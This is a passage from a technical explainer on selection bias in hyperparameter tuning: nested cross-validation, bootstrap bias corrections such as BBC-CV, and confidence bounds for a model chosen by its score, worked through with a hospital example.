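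Two nested runs with different folds would sometimes choose different algorithms too, so disagreement doesn't show that the faster method chose worse. To judge whether the differences in accuracy mattered, Wainer and Cawley compared them with a threshold of irrelevance. For each split, they calculated the gap between each chosen algorithm's nested score and its accuracy on the other half, and used the smaller of the two gaps as the threshold. On average, the differences were 0.4 points smaller than the threshold.

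The test is fairly lenient. On a small dataset the nested score can be several points off, so a difference of a few points would count as irrelevant. The average difference also includes all the splits where the two methods agreed, which count as zero. By the same standard, the choice of algorithm did matter, because always using random forests lost 1.1 points more than the threshold.

Wainer and Cawley accept that the ordinary score is optimistic, and their argument does not justify publishing it. Choosing an algorithm by its ordinary score works because the bias is often about the same for every algorithm, which leaves the ranking at the top unchanged. Wainer and Cawley limit this claim to algorithms with one to three hyperparameters and exclude researchers who want to show that one algorithm is better than another. Their results show why, since boosted trees ranked first by ordinary scores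 but third by nested scores, and random forests moved the other way. Boosted trees had one more hyperparameter than the other two leading algorithms, which may have let their scores benefit more from luck.

The hospital could therefore choose between random forests and support vector machines by ordinary cross-validation and get a model about as good as with nesting. Nesting wouldn't change the hyperparameters either, since both methods choose them by searching on all the data. Krstajic and colleagues likewise consider nesting unnecessary when nobody needs a performance estimate. To publish an accuracy, the hospital still needs a test set, an outer loop or a correction of the winning score.

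### Cheaper and steadier versions

For some models, algebra can replace most of the training runs. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* uses an identity that holds for ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) and related methods under squared loss. In its simplest form,

held-out error = ordinary residual / (1 − h)

where h measures how strongly a case influences its own prediction. If the model misses a case by 0.6 and h is 0.25, a model trained without that case would miss it by 0.8. A matrix version does the same for whole folds. The paper applies it to a method by Bates and colleagues that is also called nested cross-validation but computes an interval for one configuration, and it cuts a typical 3,000 training runs to one.

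The identity should also help with nested tuning. With a fixed grid, every model needed leaves out one or two folds, so tuning a ridge penalty over 100 values would take about 100 training runs instead of 5,501. This shortcut requires preprocessing that stays the same across folds, and there is no equivalent for boosted trees or neural networks.

Cory-Wright and Gómez (2025), in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*, use the outer loop to improve the choice of configuration as well as its score. They measure a configuration's instability by removing one fold from the training data, retraining, and averaging the absolute change in loss over all cases. The fold with the largest change gives the instability. The search then minimises

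cross-validated error + λ × instability

Suppose configuration A has an error of 20 and an instability of 4, and B has an error of 21 and an instability of 1. With λ = 0, which is the ordinary rule, the search selects A. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 20 + 0.5 × 4 = 22 for A and 21 + 0.5 × 1 = 21.5 for B, so it selects B. The outer loop tries a short list of values for λ, including zero, and keeps the one with the lowest outer error.

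They compared this with ordinary five-fold cross-validation on 13 regression datasets, using decision trees and linear models limited to a few features. The test error in the table is the average squared error on held-out records.

| | Sparse linear models | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score compared with test error | 12.3% below | 10.3% below |
| Outer score compared with test error | 5.8% above | 0.2% above |
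| Average change in test error | −5.6% | −6.8% |
| Datasets with lower / higher test error | 4 / 5 | 9 / 4 |
| Running time compared with ordinary search | 18 times | 42 times |

The outer loop makes the scores better calibrated, and the stability term contributes little to this. The gain in test error is less convincing for linear models, where more datasets got worse than better and most of the average improvement came from a few small datasets. Cory-Wright and Gómez also prove, for a simplified form of ridge regression, that the method helps when the data are noisy and hurts when the signal is strong. In their simulations, it reduced test error by up to 6% with noisy data and raised it by up to 2% with a strong signal.

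The outer score still has some selection bias because it is the lowest across the values of λ. The decision trees had only seven values, so this bias should be much smaller than for a search over every configuration.

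## Correcting the score from predictions already made

With 100 configurations and ten folds, the hospital needs 10,011 training runs for nested cross-validation, compared with 1,001 for the search alone. Several methods estimate the selection bias from the search's existing output, with no new patients and usually no new training. Most of them need the prediction matrix, a table with one row per patient and one column per configuration. Each entry is the configuration's prediction for that patient, made by a model trained without that patient. The hospital's matrix would have 400 rows and 100 columns. The hospital has to save these predictions during the search, because common tools discard them. *GridSearchCV*, for example, keeps each configuration's score on each fold but not the individual predictions.

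### Treating each fold as a small search

Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, proposed the simplest of these methods. It needs only the fold scores. In each fold, the analyst compares the error of the overall winner with the lowest error that any configuration achieved in that fold. With K folds, and eₖ for the error in fold k,

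estimated bias = (1/K) × Σₖ [eₖ(overall winner) − lowest eₖ of any configuration]

The analyst adds this bias to the winner's cross-validated error. Suppose the hospital has five folds of 80 patients and three configurations, which make these numbers of mistakes:

| Configuration | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 18 | 14 | 19 | 13 | 80 | 20.0% |
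| B | 19 | 14 | 17 | 15 | 18 | 83 | 20.8% |
| C | 17 | 20 | 16 | 18 | 21 | 92 | 23.0% |
| Fewest in the fold | 16 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 72 | 18.0% |

A has the lowest average error, 20%. The lowest error in each fold averages 18%, so the estimated bias is 2 points and the corrected error is 22%. If A had had the lowest error in every fold, the correction would have been zero.

Tibshirani and Tibshirani tried this on 128 tissue samples with measurements of 4,718 genes, using half the samples for the search and half for testing. The selected model's cross-validated error was 4.7% and the estimated bias was 2.7 percentage points, for a corrected error of 7.4%. The error on the test half was 8%. Over 100 repetitions, the corrected error averaged 7.3% and the test error averaged 7.8%.

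The method relies on two approximations with opposite effects. It treats the winner's error in a single fold as unbiased, although that fold helped to choose the winner, and this makes the correction too small. Tibshirani and Tibshirani acknowledge this flaw. The method also treats the lowest error in one fold as being as reliable as the lowest error overall, although a single fold is much noisier, and this makes the correction too large. For tied configurations with normally distributed errors, the method estimates the bias as √K − 1 times its true size, where K is the number of folds. The estimate is exactly right with four folds, 1.2 times the true bias with five and 2.2 times with ten.

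Their simulations fit this calculation fairly well. On 40 cases with 1,000 features and no signal, the best nearest-neighbour configuration had a cross-validated error of 43.0%, 7.0 points below the true 50%. The correction added 14.7 points with ten folds and 9.4 with five. Boosted trees showed the same pattern, but for the other three classifiers the ten-fold result was within about a point of 50%.

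The method fails when folds are very small. With leave-one-out cross-validation and many configurations, at least one configuration will probably predict correctly for each held-out patient, making the lowest error zero in every fold. The estimated bias then equals the winner's own error, and the correction doubles it. Tsamardinos and colleagues give the example of a multiclass problem in which the method corrects the winner's error from 70% to 140%. Correction matters most for small samples, which also have the smallest folds.

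### Bootstrap bias correction

Tsamardinos and colleagues avoid small folds by resampling the rows of the whole prediction matrix. They call the method BBC-CV, for bootstrap bias corrected cross-validation. The hospital would proceed as follows:

1. Cross-validate all 100 configurations and store the prediction matrix.
2. Draw 400 rows at random with replacement. Some patients appear several times, and about 147 don't appear at all.
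3. Find the configuration with the best score on the drawn rows.
4. Score that configuration on the rows left out.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times and average the scores from step 4.

The average is the corrected estimate. The hospital still uses the configuration with the best score on all 400 rows, retrained on all the patients.

The procedure can be done by hand for ten patients and three configurations. In this matrix, 1 marks a correct prediction and 0 a wrong one.

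| Patient | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A wins the ordinary search with an accuracy of 80%, ahead of B with 70% and C with 60%. Four draws might go like this:

| Patients drawn | Correct for A, B, C | Winner | Left out | Winner's score on them |
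|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 8, 10 | 9, 5, 6 | A | 2, 5, 9 | 2 of 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 9, 9, 10, 10 | 6, 9, 7 | B | 5, 7, 8 | 1 of 3 |
| 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 9, 6, 7 | A | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 3 of 4 |
| 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 6, 8, 8, 9, 10 | 8, 7, 5 | A | 3, 5, 7 | 3 of 3 |

The corrected accuracy is the average of the four scores, 69%, instead of 80%. Four draws from ten patients are far too few for a reliable figure, but a computer can run 1,000 draws on the hospital's full matrix in seconds.

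Step 3 can use any selection rule, such as taking the simplest configuration among those close to the best, as long as the hospital used the same rule in the real search. The method also works with any performance measure, but AUC requires scores on a common scale because it compares patients across the ten fold models whose predictions make up the matrix. If one model gives risks between 0.1 and 0.3 and another between 0.4 and 0.9, comparing their risks directly is meaningless. If the hospital repeats the cross-validation with new folds, each draw must include all of a patient's predictions or none, because a patient who is hard to predict in one repetition is usually hard to predict in the others.

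### Why the correction works and why it errs on the low side

Step 3 picks the winner using the drawn patients, and step 4 scores it on the others, so luck on the drawn patients does not raise the winner's score. In the earlier example of 50 models that were all truly 80% accurate, the best score averaged 86.4%, whereas the bootstrap estimate would average 80%.

After cross-validation, the drawn and left-out patients are not fully separate, because the left-out patients helped train the models that made predictions for the drawn patients. Mnich, Kitlas Golińska and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Bias Corrected Cross Validation applied to Super Learning*, expect this overlap to make the estimate slightly optimistic. They expect the duplicated rows to have the opposite effect, because a sample with duplicates holds less information than its size suggests.

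The duplicates are the main reason the estimate tends to be low. A score computed on 400 rows drawn with replacement is about as noisy as a score on 200 separate patients. The bootstrap therefore picks a poor configuration more often than the real search does, which lowers the estimate.

The corrected score is not pessimistic when the configurations are tied, because they all perform equally well. The pessimism is largest when one configuration is better, but not by enough to be selected in every bootstrap draw. In the earlier example, with one model at 90%, 49 at 80% and 200 validation patients, about 7% of searches selected an 80% model, but roughly a third of the bootstrap draws would. The corrected score would average around 87%, about 2 points below the selected model's average true accuracy of 89.3%. The uncorrected score was only 0.8 points too high, so the correction makes the estimate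 worse here. With 5,000 patients, practically every draw would select the 90% model, and the corrected score would match the uncorrected one.

BBC-CV removes the optimistic bias from selection but not the pessimistic bias from training on fewer patients, so the two can no longer cancel.

### Resampling whole folds, and the interval

Paraschakis and colleagues describe a faster version, BBC-F, which resamples folds instead of patients. It reduces the matrix to one row per fold, holding each configuration's score on that fold. It then draws folds with replacement, picks the configuration with the best average on the drawn folds and scores it on the folds left out. With 400 patients and ten folds, each draw handles 10 rows instead of 400. BBC-F needs only the fold scores in *GridSearchCV*. With AUC, predictions from different folds don't need to share a scale, because each fold's AUC comes from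 a single model.

The drawback is coarser resampling. With five folds, only 126 combinations are possible, and about 4% of draws include every fold, which leaves no data to score on. Ten folds give 92,378 combinations. In a 2024 comparison of interval methods by Paraschakis and colleagues, three of whom work for a company that sells automated machine learning, the two versions performed about equally well.

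Either version also gives a confidence interval. The analyst sorts the 1,000 scores from step 4 and takes the 25th and 975th as the limits of a 95% interval, known as a percentile interval. For a one-sided 95% lower bound, the analyst takes the 50th lowest score.

The BBC-CV interval tends to be too wide. Each score in step 4 comes from only about 37% of the patients, so the scores vary more than a score on all the patients would. If a single configuration were selected in every draw, with an accuracy of 80% on 400 patients, the ordinary interval would extend 3.9 points either side and the percentile interval about 5.1. Tsamardinos and colleagues found such intervals too wide with 20 cases and better calibrated with 100. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds narrowed them, with little further gain after three or four repetitions. With 500 cases, the intervals contained the true score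 less often than they should, mainly because the estimates for two datasets were too pessimistic and most of the true scores there lay above the upper limit.

### The 2018 experiments

Tsamardinos and colleagues first tested the method on simulated prediction matrices. They combined seven sample sizes from 20 to 1,000, seven configuration counts from 50 to 2,000, and four distributions of true accuracy with averages from 60% to 90%, and generated 500 matrices for each of the 196 combinations.

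The winner's uncorrected accuracy was too high in every setting, by up to 0.17. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. BBC-CV was more conservative than nested cross-validation by 0.013 on average and by 0.034 at worst, with 20 cases. The Tibshirani correction was too small with 20 or 40 cases and too large with 60 or more. (They plotted only the settings with an average accuracy of 60% and described the others as similar.)

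Tsamardinos and colleagues generated the simulated predictions directly, without training any models, so the simulation does not test for one possible problem, that the left-out patients influence the predictions for the drawn ones. The configurations' true accuracies also varied a good deal, with a standard deviation between 4 and 12 points, and the results might have been different if the accuracies had been closer together.

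Tsamardinos and colleagues trained more than 135 million models on nine real datasets. They drew 1,060 samples of 20 to 500 cases and compared each estimate of AUC with the final model's performance on reserved cases. BBC-CV and nested cross-validation both had low bias, though it varied between datasets. BBC-CV was mostly conservative, but it was optimistic for samples of 40 cases from one dataset and 60 to 100 cases from another. Nested cross-validation overestimated AUC by about 0.03 for samples of 40 cases from two datasets. The Tibshirani correction performed worst of all the corrections.

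They then ran BBC-CV with ten repetitions of the cross-validation, which takes about as many training runs as nested cross-validation. With 40 cases or more, this nearly always produced a model at least as good as BBC-CV with one repetition, and it beat the models from nested cross-validation on seven of the nine datasets. The accuracy of the estimate stayed about the same. A hospital that can do 10,000 training runs may therefore get a better model by repeating the search with new folds than by nesting it, provided that its list of configurations is fixed.

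Mnich and colleagues, who did not develop the method, tested it on combinations of six learning algorithms. One of their rules picks the best algorithm, which is an ordinary search over six configurations. They simulated 100 datasets of each size, each with 5,000 features, and also measured the AUC on new data. The last two columns show the selected model's AUC when trained on 90% of the cases, as in the folds, and on all of them.

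| Cases | Best score, uncorrected | Bootstrap correction | Nested cross-validation | New data, 90% of cases | New data, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.822 | 0.797 | 0.794 | 0.816 | 0.851 |

The bootstrap estimate was within 0.02 of the nested estimate at every sample size. With 200 cases, the uncorrected score was 0.029 below the final model's true AUC, and the correction widened the gap to 0.054. The search covered only six configurations, so selection bias was small, and the final model gained more from training on the last 10% of the data than selection had added to the score. The correction is more useful for a search over hundreds of configurations.

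### Corrections that model the errors

Instead of resampling, an analyst can calculate how likely each configuration was to win. Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix (2011), in *Correcting the optimally selected resampling-based error rate*, estimate the error after selection as a weighted average:

corrected error = Σⱼ (probability that configuration j wins) × (estimated error of j)

If A, B and C in the five-fold example had probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the corrected error would be 0.6 × 20.0 + 0.3 × 20.75 + 0.1 × 23.0 = 20.5%. The result always lies between the lowest and highest observed errors, whereas the Tibshirani correction and nested cross-validation can give estimates outside that range.

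To get the probabilities, Bernau and colleagues treat the estimated errors as one draw from a multivariate normal distribution. They take its means from the observed errors and its correlations from how the errors vary together across random splits. They acknowledge that error rates, as averages of zeros and ones, can't be exactly normal. Their variance formula works only for repeated random splits, not for ordinary cross-validation.

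They tested the method on four cancer datasets with gene measurements. With the true labels, its estimate was usually within 1.5 percentage points of the one from nested cross-validation. With random labels, where the true error is 50%, the winner's uncorrected error averaged 44% to 47%, depending on the dataset and the search. The weighted average raised this only to between 46% and 48%, removing at most about half of the bias. The method starts from the observed errors, so a lucky configuration gets both too low an error and too high a probability of winning. The Tibshirani correction overcorrected in the same test, averaging 53% to 56% and giving estimates of 65% or 70% in some runs.

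Ding (2014) instead uses learning curves. The method trains each classifier on random subsets of several sizes, fits a curve of the form a + b × n⁻ᶜ to its errors, where n is the number of training cases, and estimates the error from that curve. In Ding's comparison, on simulated data and seven real datasets, it corrected the bias better than nested cross-validation, the weighted average and the Tibshirani correction, with less variance. The curve can also predict how much a larger sample would help. The method requires many more training runs, and its estimates are unstable when the original sample is small. It also assumes that errors follow a curve of this form, which many learning curves don't.

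Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, return to resampling but subtract an estimated bias instead of scoring the winner on left-out rows. They study public leaderboards of language models, where the matrix has a row for each of N test tasks and a column for each model. They draw m tasks with replacement, where m is smaller than N, find the winner on those tasks, and compute

estimated bias = √(m/N) × average of (winner's score on the drawn tasks − its score on all N tasks)

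Each resample contains m tasks, fewer than the full N, because of near-ties. When two models are equally good, one will be slightly ahead on the observed tasks by luck. In a full-size resample, that lead acts as a real difference, so the lucky model comes first too often and the estimated bias is too small. In a smaller resample, the noise is large enough to hide such leads, and multiplying by √(m/N) scales the bias estimate back to N tasks.

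Xu and colleagues drew 268 tasks at a time from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The correction lowered the score of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. In simulations modelled on this leaderboard, where the true scores were known, it reduced the average amount by which the winner's score exceeded its true score from 1.41 points to 0.21. It can still leave some bias or correct too much when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise. The same calculation would apply to models scored on a single validation set, but they did not test it on cross-validated predictions, which depend on each other through the training data.

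### Searches that react to earlier scores

All these corrections assume a fixed list of configurations, which is right only for a static search. After the two-stage search described earlier, the matrix has no columns for 90 of the 110 configurations the hospital might have run, so the bootstrap cannot select them. Scores for the second-stage columns are also inflated on both the drawn and the left-out rows, so scoring the winner on the left-out rows doesn't remove the inflation. Paraschakis and colleagues note that their methods will run on the output of any search, although the effect of a dynamic search is unclear.

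The closest thing to a measurement comes from BBCD-CV, a version of BBC-CV that drops weak configurations early. After each fold, it finds the configuration that scores best on the predictions made so far. It then draws the rows with replacement 1,000 times and counts how often each other configuration does worse than this leader. A configuration that does worse in more than 99% of the draws gets no further training. The validation scores therefore determine which columns of the matrix are completed.

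With 500 cases, this method typically needed between a fifth and a half of the full search's training runs, and close to a tenth on one dataset. The final models were as good as those from the full search on most datasets and at most 1.4% worse on the rest. The corrected score had the same bias as BBC-CV's.

With 100 cases or fewer, the corrected score was more biased than BBC-CV's on the real datasets, and the final models performed up to 9% worse. Most of these searches had dropped more than 95% of the configurations after about the first two folds, when the test had only a few predictions to use. Tsamardinos and colleagues recommend waiting for at least 50 predictions before dropping any configurations, which means after the fifth fold with 100 cases and ten folds.

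The simulations were more favourable: BBCD-CV was on average only 0.005 more conservative than nested cross-validation. Greasidou (2017) ran similar simulations in *Bias Correction of the Cross-Validation Performance Estimate and Speed Up* and found that dropping configurations early without the bootstrap correction left the score clearly optimistic for up to about 300 cases, so the correction is still needed with early dropping.

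Early dropping, like successive halving, never adds configurations to the list, so the good result at 500 cases doesn't apply to Bayesian optimisation or hand tuning, which do. If the hospital has searched in one of those ways and set no patients aside, the bootstrap should still remove the part of the optimism that comes from picking the best column, but the corrected score may remain too high by an unknown amount. Measuring that amount requires new patients or a full rerun of the search inside an outer loop.

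## Confidence intervals for a model chosen by its score

A 95% interval around the best cross-validated score can miss the model's true performance for two reasons. The folds share training data, so the usual standard error is too small even if the hospital tried only one configuration. The hospital also chose the configuration because it scored highest, which shifts the whole interval up. Most corrections address only one of these problems.

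### Why shared training data make the interval too narrow

The usual standard error treats the 400 losses from a cross-validation as independent. Three numbers describe how they actually vary: a₁ is the variance of one patient's loss, a₂ is the covariance between two patients in the same fold, and a₃ is the covariance between two patients in different folds, each of whom helped to train the model that scored the other. With n patients and K folds, the variance of the cross-validated error is

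a₁/n + a₂ × (n/K − 1)/n + a₃ × (n − n/K)/n

The usual formula keeps only the first term. The covariances are typically positive, and even tiny ones matter because each patient forms a pair with 399 others. Suppose the accuracy is 0.80, so that a₁ is 0.16 and the usual standard error is 2.0 points. If every pair of losses had a correlation of 0.0025, the variance would double and the standard error would be 2.8 points. In the simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, Bates and colleagues found that the true variance was 2.65 times the estimate, so the intervals had to be 1.6 times as wide (the square root of 2.65).

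The hospital can't solve this by estimating a₂ and a₃ from the same cross-validation. Bates and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet that no estimate of the variance from a single run is unbiased in general. The obstacle is that the true error, μ, is unknown. The natural way to estimate a variance is from products of losses. A loss multiplied by itself averages μ² + a₁, a product of two losses from the same fold averages μ² + a₂, and a product of two losses from different folds averages μ² + a₃. Because the three weights in the variance formula add up to 1, combining the products with those weights gives, on average, the variance plus μ². Removing μ² requires an estimate of it, and every estimate from the same run also includes a covariance. If shared training data push all 400 losses up together, the result looks just like a configuration with a higher true error.

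### Measuring the error of cross-validation directly

Bates and colleagues get around the proof by running more than one cross-validation. They repeat it on part of the data and check how far each result falls from the error on patients it never used:

1. Divide the patients into K folds at random and set one fold aside.
2. Cross-validate the configuration on the other K − 1 folds and record the average error.
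3. Train the configuration on all of those K − 1 folds and record its average error on the fold set aside.
4. Compute A, the squared difference between the two errors, and B, the variance of the losses in the fold set aside divided by the number of patients in it.
5. Repeat this for every fold and for many random divisions, then average A and B.

On average, A equals the squared error of the cross-validated score plus the sampling noise in the fold set aside. B estimates that noise, so A − B estimates the squared error. This estimate applies to a sample (K − 1)/K times the full size, and multiplying it by (K − 1)/K adjusts it to the full sample. If A averages 0.0030 and B averages 0.0020 with five folds of 80 patients, the difference is 0.0010 and the adjusted value is 0.0008. Its square root gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points instead of 2.0.

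The tests used intervals meant to miss the true value 10% of the time. With 1,000 features and 90 examples, the ordinary interval missed it 28% of the time and the new one 13%. With 200 examples, the rates were 21% and 8%. For least squares with 20 features, the ordinary interval had poor coverage until there were about 400 examples. The new intervals were between 1.2 and 1.9 times as wide as the ordinary ones.

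The method also takes a lot of computation. Bates and colleagues used ten folds and 200 random divisions of the data, which requires 20,000 training runs for one configuration. They expect the method to help with hyperparameter tuning but didn't study that. It doesn't remove selection bias, because it has no inner hyperparameter search.

### Coverage on real datasets

Simon Roth measured the 55% coverage mentioned earlier with fixed settings, so selection did not affect it. For each dataset, Roth set aside half the rows and ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half. The usual interval was the average of the five AUCs plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by √5. Roth counted the interval as correct if it contained the AUC on the rows set aside. Coverage was 56% for logistic regression and 55% for both random forests and decision trees.

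Roth then compared different ways of building a 95% interval, this time with three repetitions of the cross-validation.

| Interval | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula with 1.96 | 61.4% | 57.2% |
| Larger multiplier from the t distribution | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| Variance enlarged for overlapping folds | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Cross-validation rerun on 500 bootstrap samples | 66.9% | 22.4% |
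| Standard deviation of fold scores, not divided by √K | 87.4% | 86.5% |

These figures exaggerate the effect of fold dependence. The held-out rows give only an estimate of the true AUC, and that estimate is about as noisy as the cross-validated score because each comes from half the data. Even with independent folds, an interval built from five fold scores and the multiplier 1.96 would cover the true AUC 88% of the time but this estimate only about 76% of the time. The drop from 76% to 55% is a better measure of the effect of dependence, though the smaller training sets inside the folds may also contribute to it.

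Duplicated rows are a likelier cause of the 22.4% for decision trees than the trees' instability, which is Roth's explanation. A bootstrap sample contains copies of many rows, and an ordinary random split puts some copies in the training folds and others in the test fold. An unrestricted tree can memorise a row and then predict its copy correctly, so its AUC is too high.

Roth recommends the undivided standard deviation. With 400 patients, five folds and an accuracy of 0.80, that interval would extend about 8.8 percentage points on either side of the score, compared with 3.9 for the usual interval. It is wider by a factor of √K, where K is the number of folds, regardless of how strong the dependence is. With ten folds, it would be more than three times as wide as the usual interval.

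### Which true value the interval should contain

If the hospital scores its models on one separate set of validation patients, it avoids the problems caused by folds but still has to correct for selection. The first step is to choose which quantity to estimate. The identity from Berman and colleagues contains three: the gap between the winning score and the winner's true accuracy, the gap between the winning score and the best true accuracy, and the regret. In the earlier example, the winner's true accuracy was 79% and the best configuration's was 81%, so an interval from 80% to 84% would contain the best configuration's accuracy but not the winner's.

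A hospital that will use the winning model needs the first target, because that model will make the predictions for its patients. The second target suits a researcher who wants to know how well an algorithm could perform if tuned perfectly. Regret matters when designing the search, and it depends only on which configuration the hospital picks, not on the accuracy it reports.

In simulated experiments with two options, Berman and colleagues found that the uncorrected scores were best for choosing between them. Cross-fitting (choosing on one part of the data, scoring on another, then swapping the two parts) gave the least biased estimate of the chosen option's true value, except when the options differed so much that no correction was needed. The hospital should therefore choose its model with the uncorrected scores and correct only the score it reports. Corrections also add variance, which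 can make it harder to show that a new model beats an existing one.

If the question is whether a revised model beats the winner, selection bias can even be harmless. Suppose the hospital trains the winning model for longer and compares the two versions on the same 200 validation patients. The old version's score includes luck that the new version shares only in part, so the comparison tends to favour the old one. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, prove that a standard paired test stays valid in this situation. It counts b, the patients whom only the new version gets right, and c, those whom only the old version gets right, and computes

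p = probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin

With b = 10 and c = 3, p is 0.046, so the hospital would accept the new version at the 5% level. For each possible winner, the chance of accepting a version that is no better is at most 5%, however strongly the models' errors are correlated. This guarantee holds only if the hospital fixed its plan for the revision before seeing any validation scores. Chen and Li give an example where it fails because the validation data influenced the choice of new version. The test does not measure how accurate either version is.

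### Bounds that hold for every configuration at once

The Bonferroni correction gives the bound for each of the 50 configurations an error rate of 0.05/50, or 0.1%, which raises the multiplier for a one-sided bound from 1.645 to 3.09. All 50 bounds then hold simultaneously at least 95% of the time, so the winner's bound holds at least that often, whatever rule picked the winner.

| Configurations compared | Multiplier | Distance of the bound below the score, 200 cases (points) |
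|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 7.3 |
| 50 | 3.09 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 3.29 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.89 | 11.0 |

When all 50 configurations are truly 80% accurate and their errors are independent, the typical winner scores 86.4%. Its ordinary lower bound is 81.7%, which is above the true accuracy, while its simultaneous lower bound is 77.7%. The simultaneous bound exceeds the true accuracy only if at least one of the 50 scores is more than 3.09 standard errors too high. Each score has a 0.1% chance of being that high, so the bound's coverage is 0.999⁵⁰, or 95.1%, almost exactly the intended 95%.

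The simultaneous correction is too large when one configuration is clearly best. Suppose one model is truly 90% accurate, the other 49 are truly 80% accurate, and the best model wins with a score of 90%. The standard error of that score is 2.12 points, so the ordinary lower bound is 86.5% and the simultaneous lower bound is 83.4%. The simultaneous bound is about three points lower because it also covers the other 49 models, which had little chance of winning.

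The Bonferroni correction also ignores the correlation between the configurations' scores. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.75, a multiplier of about 2.6 would be enough for 50 configurations. The hospital can estimate the multiplier from its predictions by resampling the validation patients. For each resample, it records the largest rise in any configuration's score above its original value, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these largest rises is the multiplier.

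As with the limit on the bias, the count must include every configuration the search could have tried. The two-stage search ran 20 configurations but could have tried 110, so the multiplier is 3.32 rather than 2.81. With this larger multiplier, the bound holds even though the search used earlier scores to choose later configurations.

### Sending several finalists to the test set

The usual advice is to evaluate one model on the test set and compute one confidence interval. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (Rink and Brannath, 2023) presents a method for evaluating several shortlisted models on the test set, selecting the best, and still reporting a valid lower confidence bound for its performance.

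The correction starts from bootstrap tilting, a way of computing a lower confidence bound for one model. Suppose a model gets 172 of 200 test patients right, or 86%. The method gives less sampling weight to the patients the model got right, so that its weighted accuracy falls below 86%. It then calculates how often a resample drawn with these weights would still show 86% or more. The bound is the weighted accuracy at which this happens 5% of the time, here about 81.3%. The method draws resamples only once, with equal weights, and then counts each one according to how much more or less likely it would be under each new set of weights.

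With several finalists, the method adjusts the 5%:

1. Resample the test patients thousands of times and compute every finalist's score on each resample.
2. Replace each score by its rank among the same finalist's resampled scores, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), so that finalists are comparable.
3. For each resample, record the highest rank among the finalists.
4. Find the 95th percentile of these highest ranks and call it r.
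5. Tilt the weights for the winner until a resample would reach its observed score with probability 1 − r instead of 5%.

If the finalists all make the same mistakes, their ranks are equal and r is 0.95, so the bound doesn't change. If there are 50 finalists with independent errors, r is 0.95 to the power 1/50, or about 0.999, and the bound is about as low as Bonferroni's. Real finalists fall between these cases, and the method sets r from the data.

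On a breast cancer dataset, Rink and Brannath trained 100 logistic models with different penalties on 523 cases and used 175 for testing. The single best model from cross-validation scored 96.0%, with a lower confidence bound of 92.9%. When they tested six finalists and picked the best, it also scored 96.0%, with a bound of 92.8%. A correction that ignored the correlation between finalists gave a bound of 91.3%. With twelve finalists, the bound was 92.0% when the correction accounted for the correlation and 90.7% when it did not. This was a single random split, but it shows that the correction can lower the bound only slightly when the finalists are nearly the same model.

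They also ran 5,000 simulations for each of many settings, with test sets of 50 to 150 cases. Their bound had the most reliable coverage of the seven methods compared, though it was slightly conservative in the simpler settings. Testing several finalists instead of one also gave slightly better models, mostly when samples were small.

The method works for any score that accepts weights, including AUC, and requires no training beyond that of the finalists. It needs test patients who had no role in training or choosing the finalists. Tilting fails when the winner is right on every test patient, because no change in the weights lowers its accuracy. Rink and Brannath suggest an exact binomial bound for that case.

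### Intervals given that a configuration won

Because simultaneous bounds can be less reliable when a poor configuration has won, Neufeld and colleagues describe an interval that uses only what remains uncertain once the winner is known. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the winner's score y must exceed the runner-up's score l. Given l, the winner's score follows a normal distribution cut off below l. The 95% lower bound is the true accuracy μ that solves

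Q((y − μ)/σ) / Q((l − μ)/σ) = 0.05

where σ is the standard error and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The table applies this to a winning score of 86.4% and a standard error of 2.83 points.

| Lead over the runner-up | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points (one patient) | 38% |
| 1 point | 62% |
| 3 points | 78% |
| 6 points | 81% |
| 10 points | 82% |

When the winner leads by 10 points, the bound is the same as the ordinary one. When it leads by one patient, the bound falls below the 50% that guessing would achieve. A poor configuration that won by luck would probably score only just above the cut-off, so a score there can't rule out a very low true accuracy. Near ties are normal in tuning. Among 50 equally accurate configurations with independent errors, the winner leads by only 1.1 points on average. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the expected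 width of such intervals is infinite.

The calculation also requires a precise description of how the hospital chose the winner, which is impossible for a search done by hand. An ordinary interval from an untouched test set has the same guarantee for each possible winner and works for any search, but it ignores the information left over in the selection data. Data carving recovers some of this information by choosing the winner on part of the data and computing a conditional interval from all of it. In theory it is more precise than splitting the data, but the calculation can be difficult and there is no general software for it.

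### Limiting the width of conditional intervals

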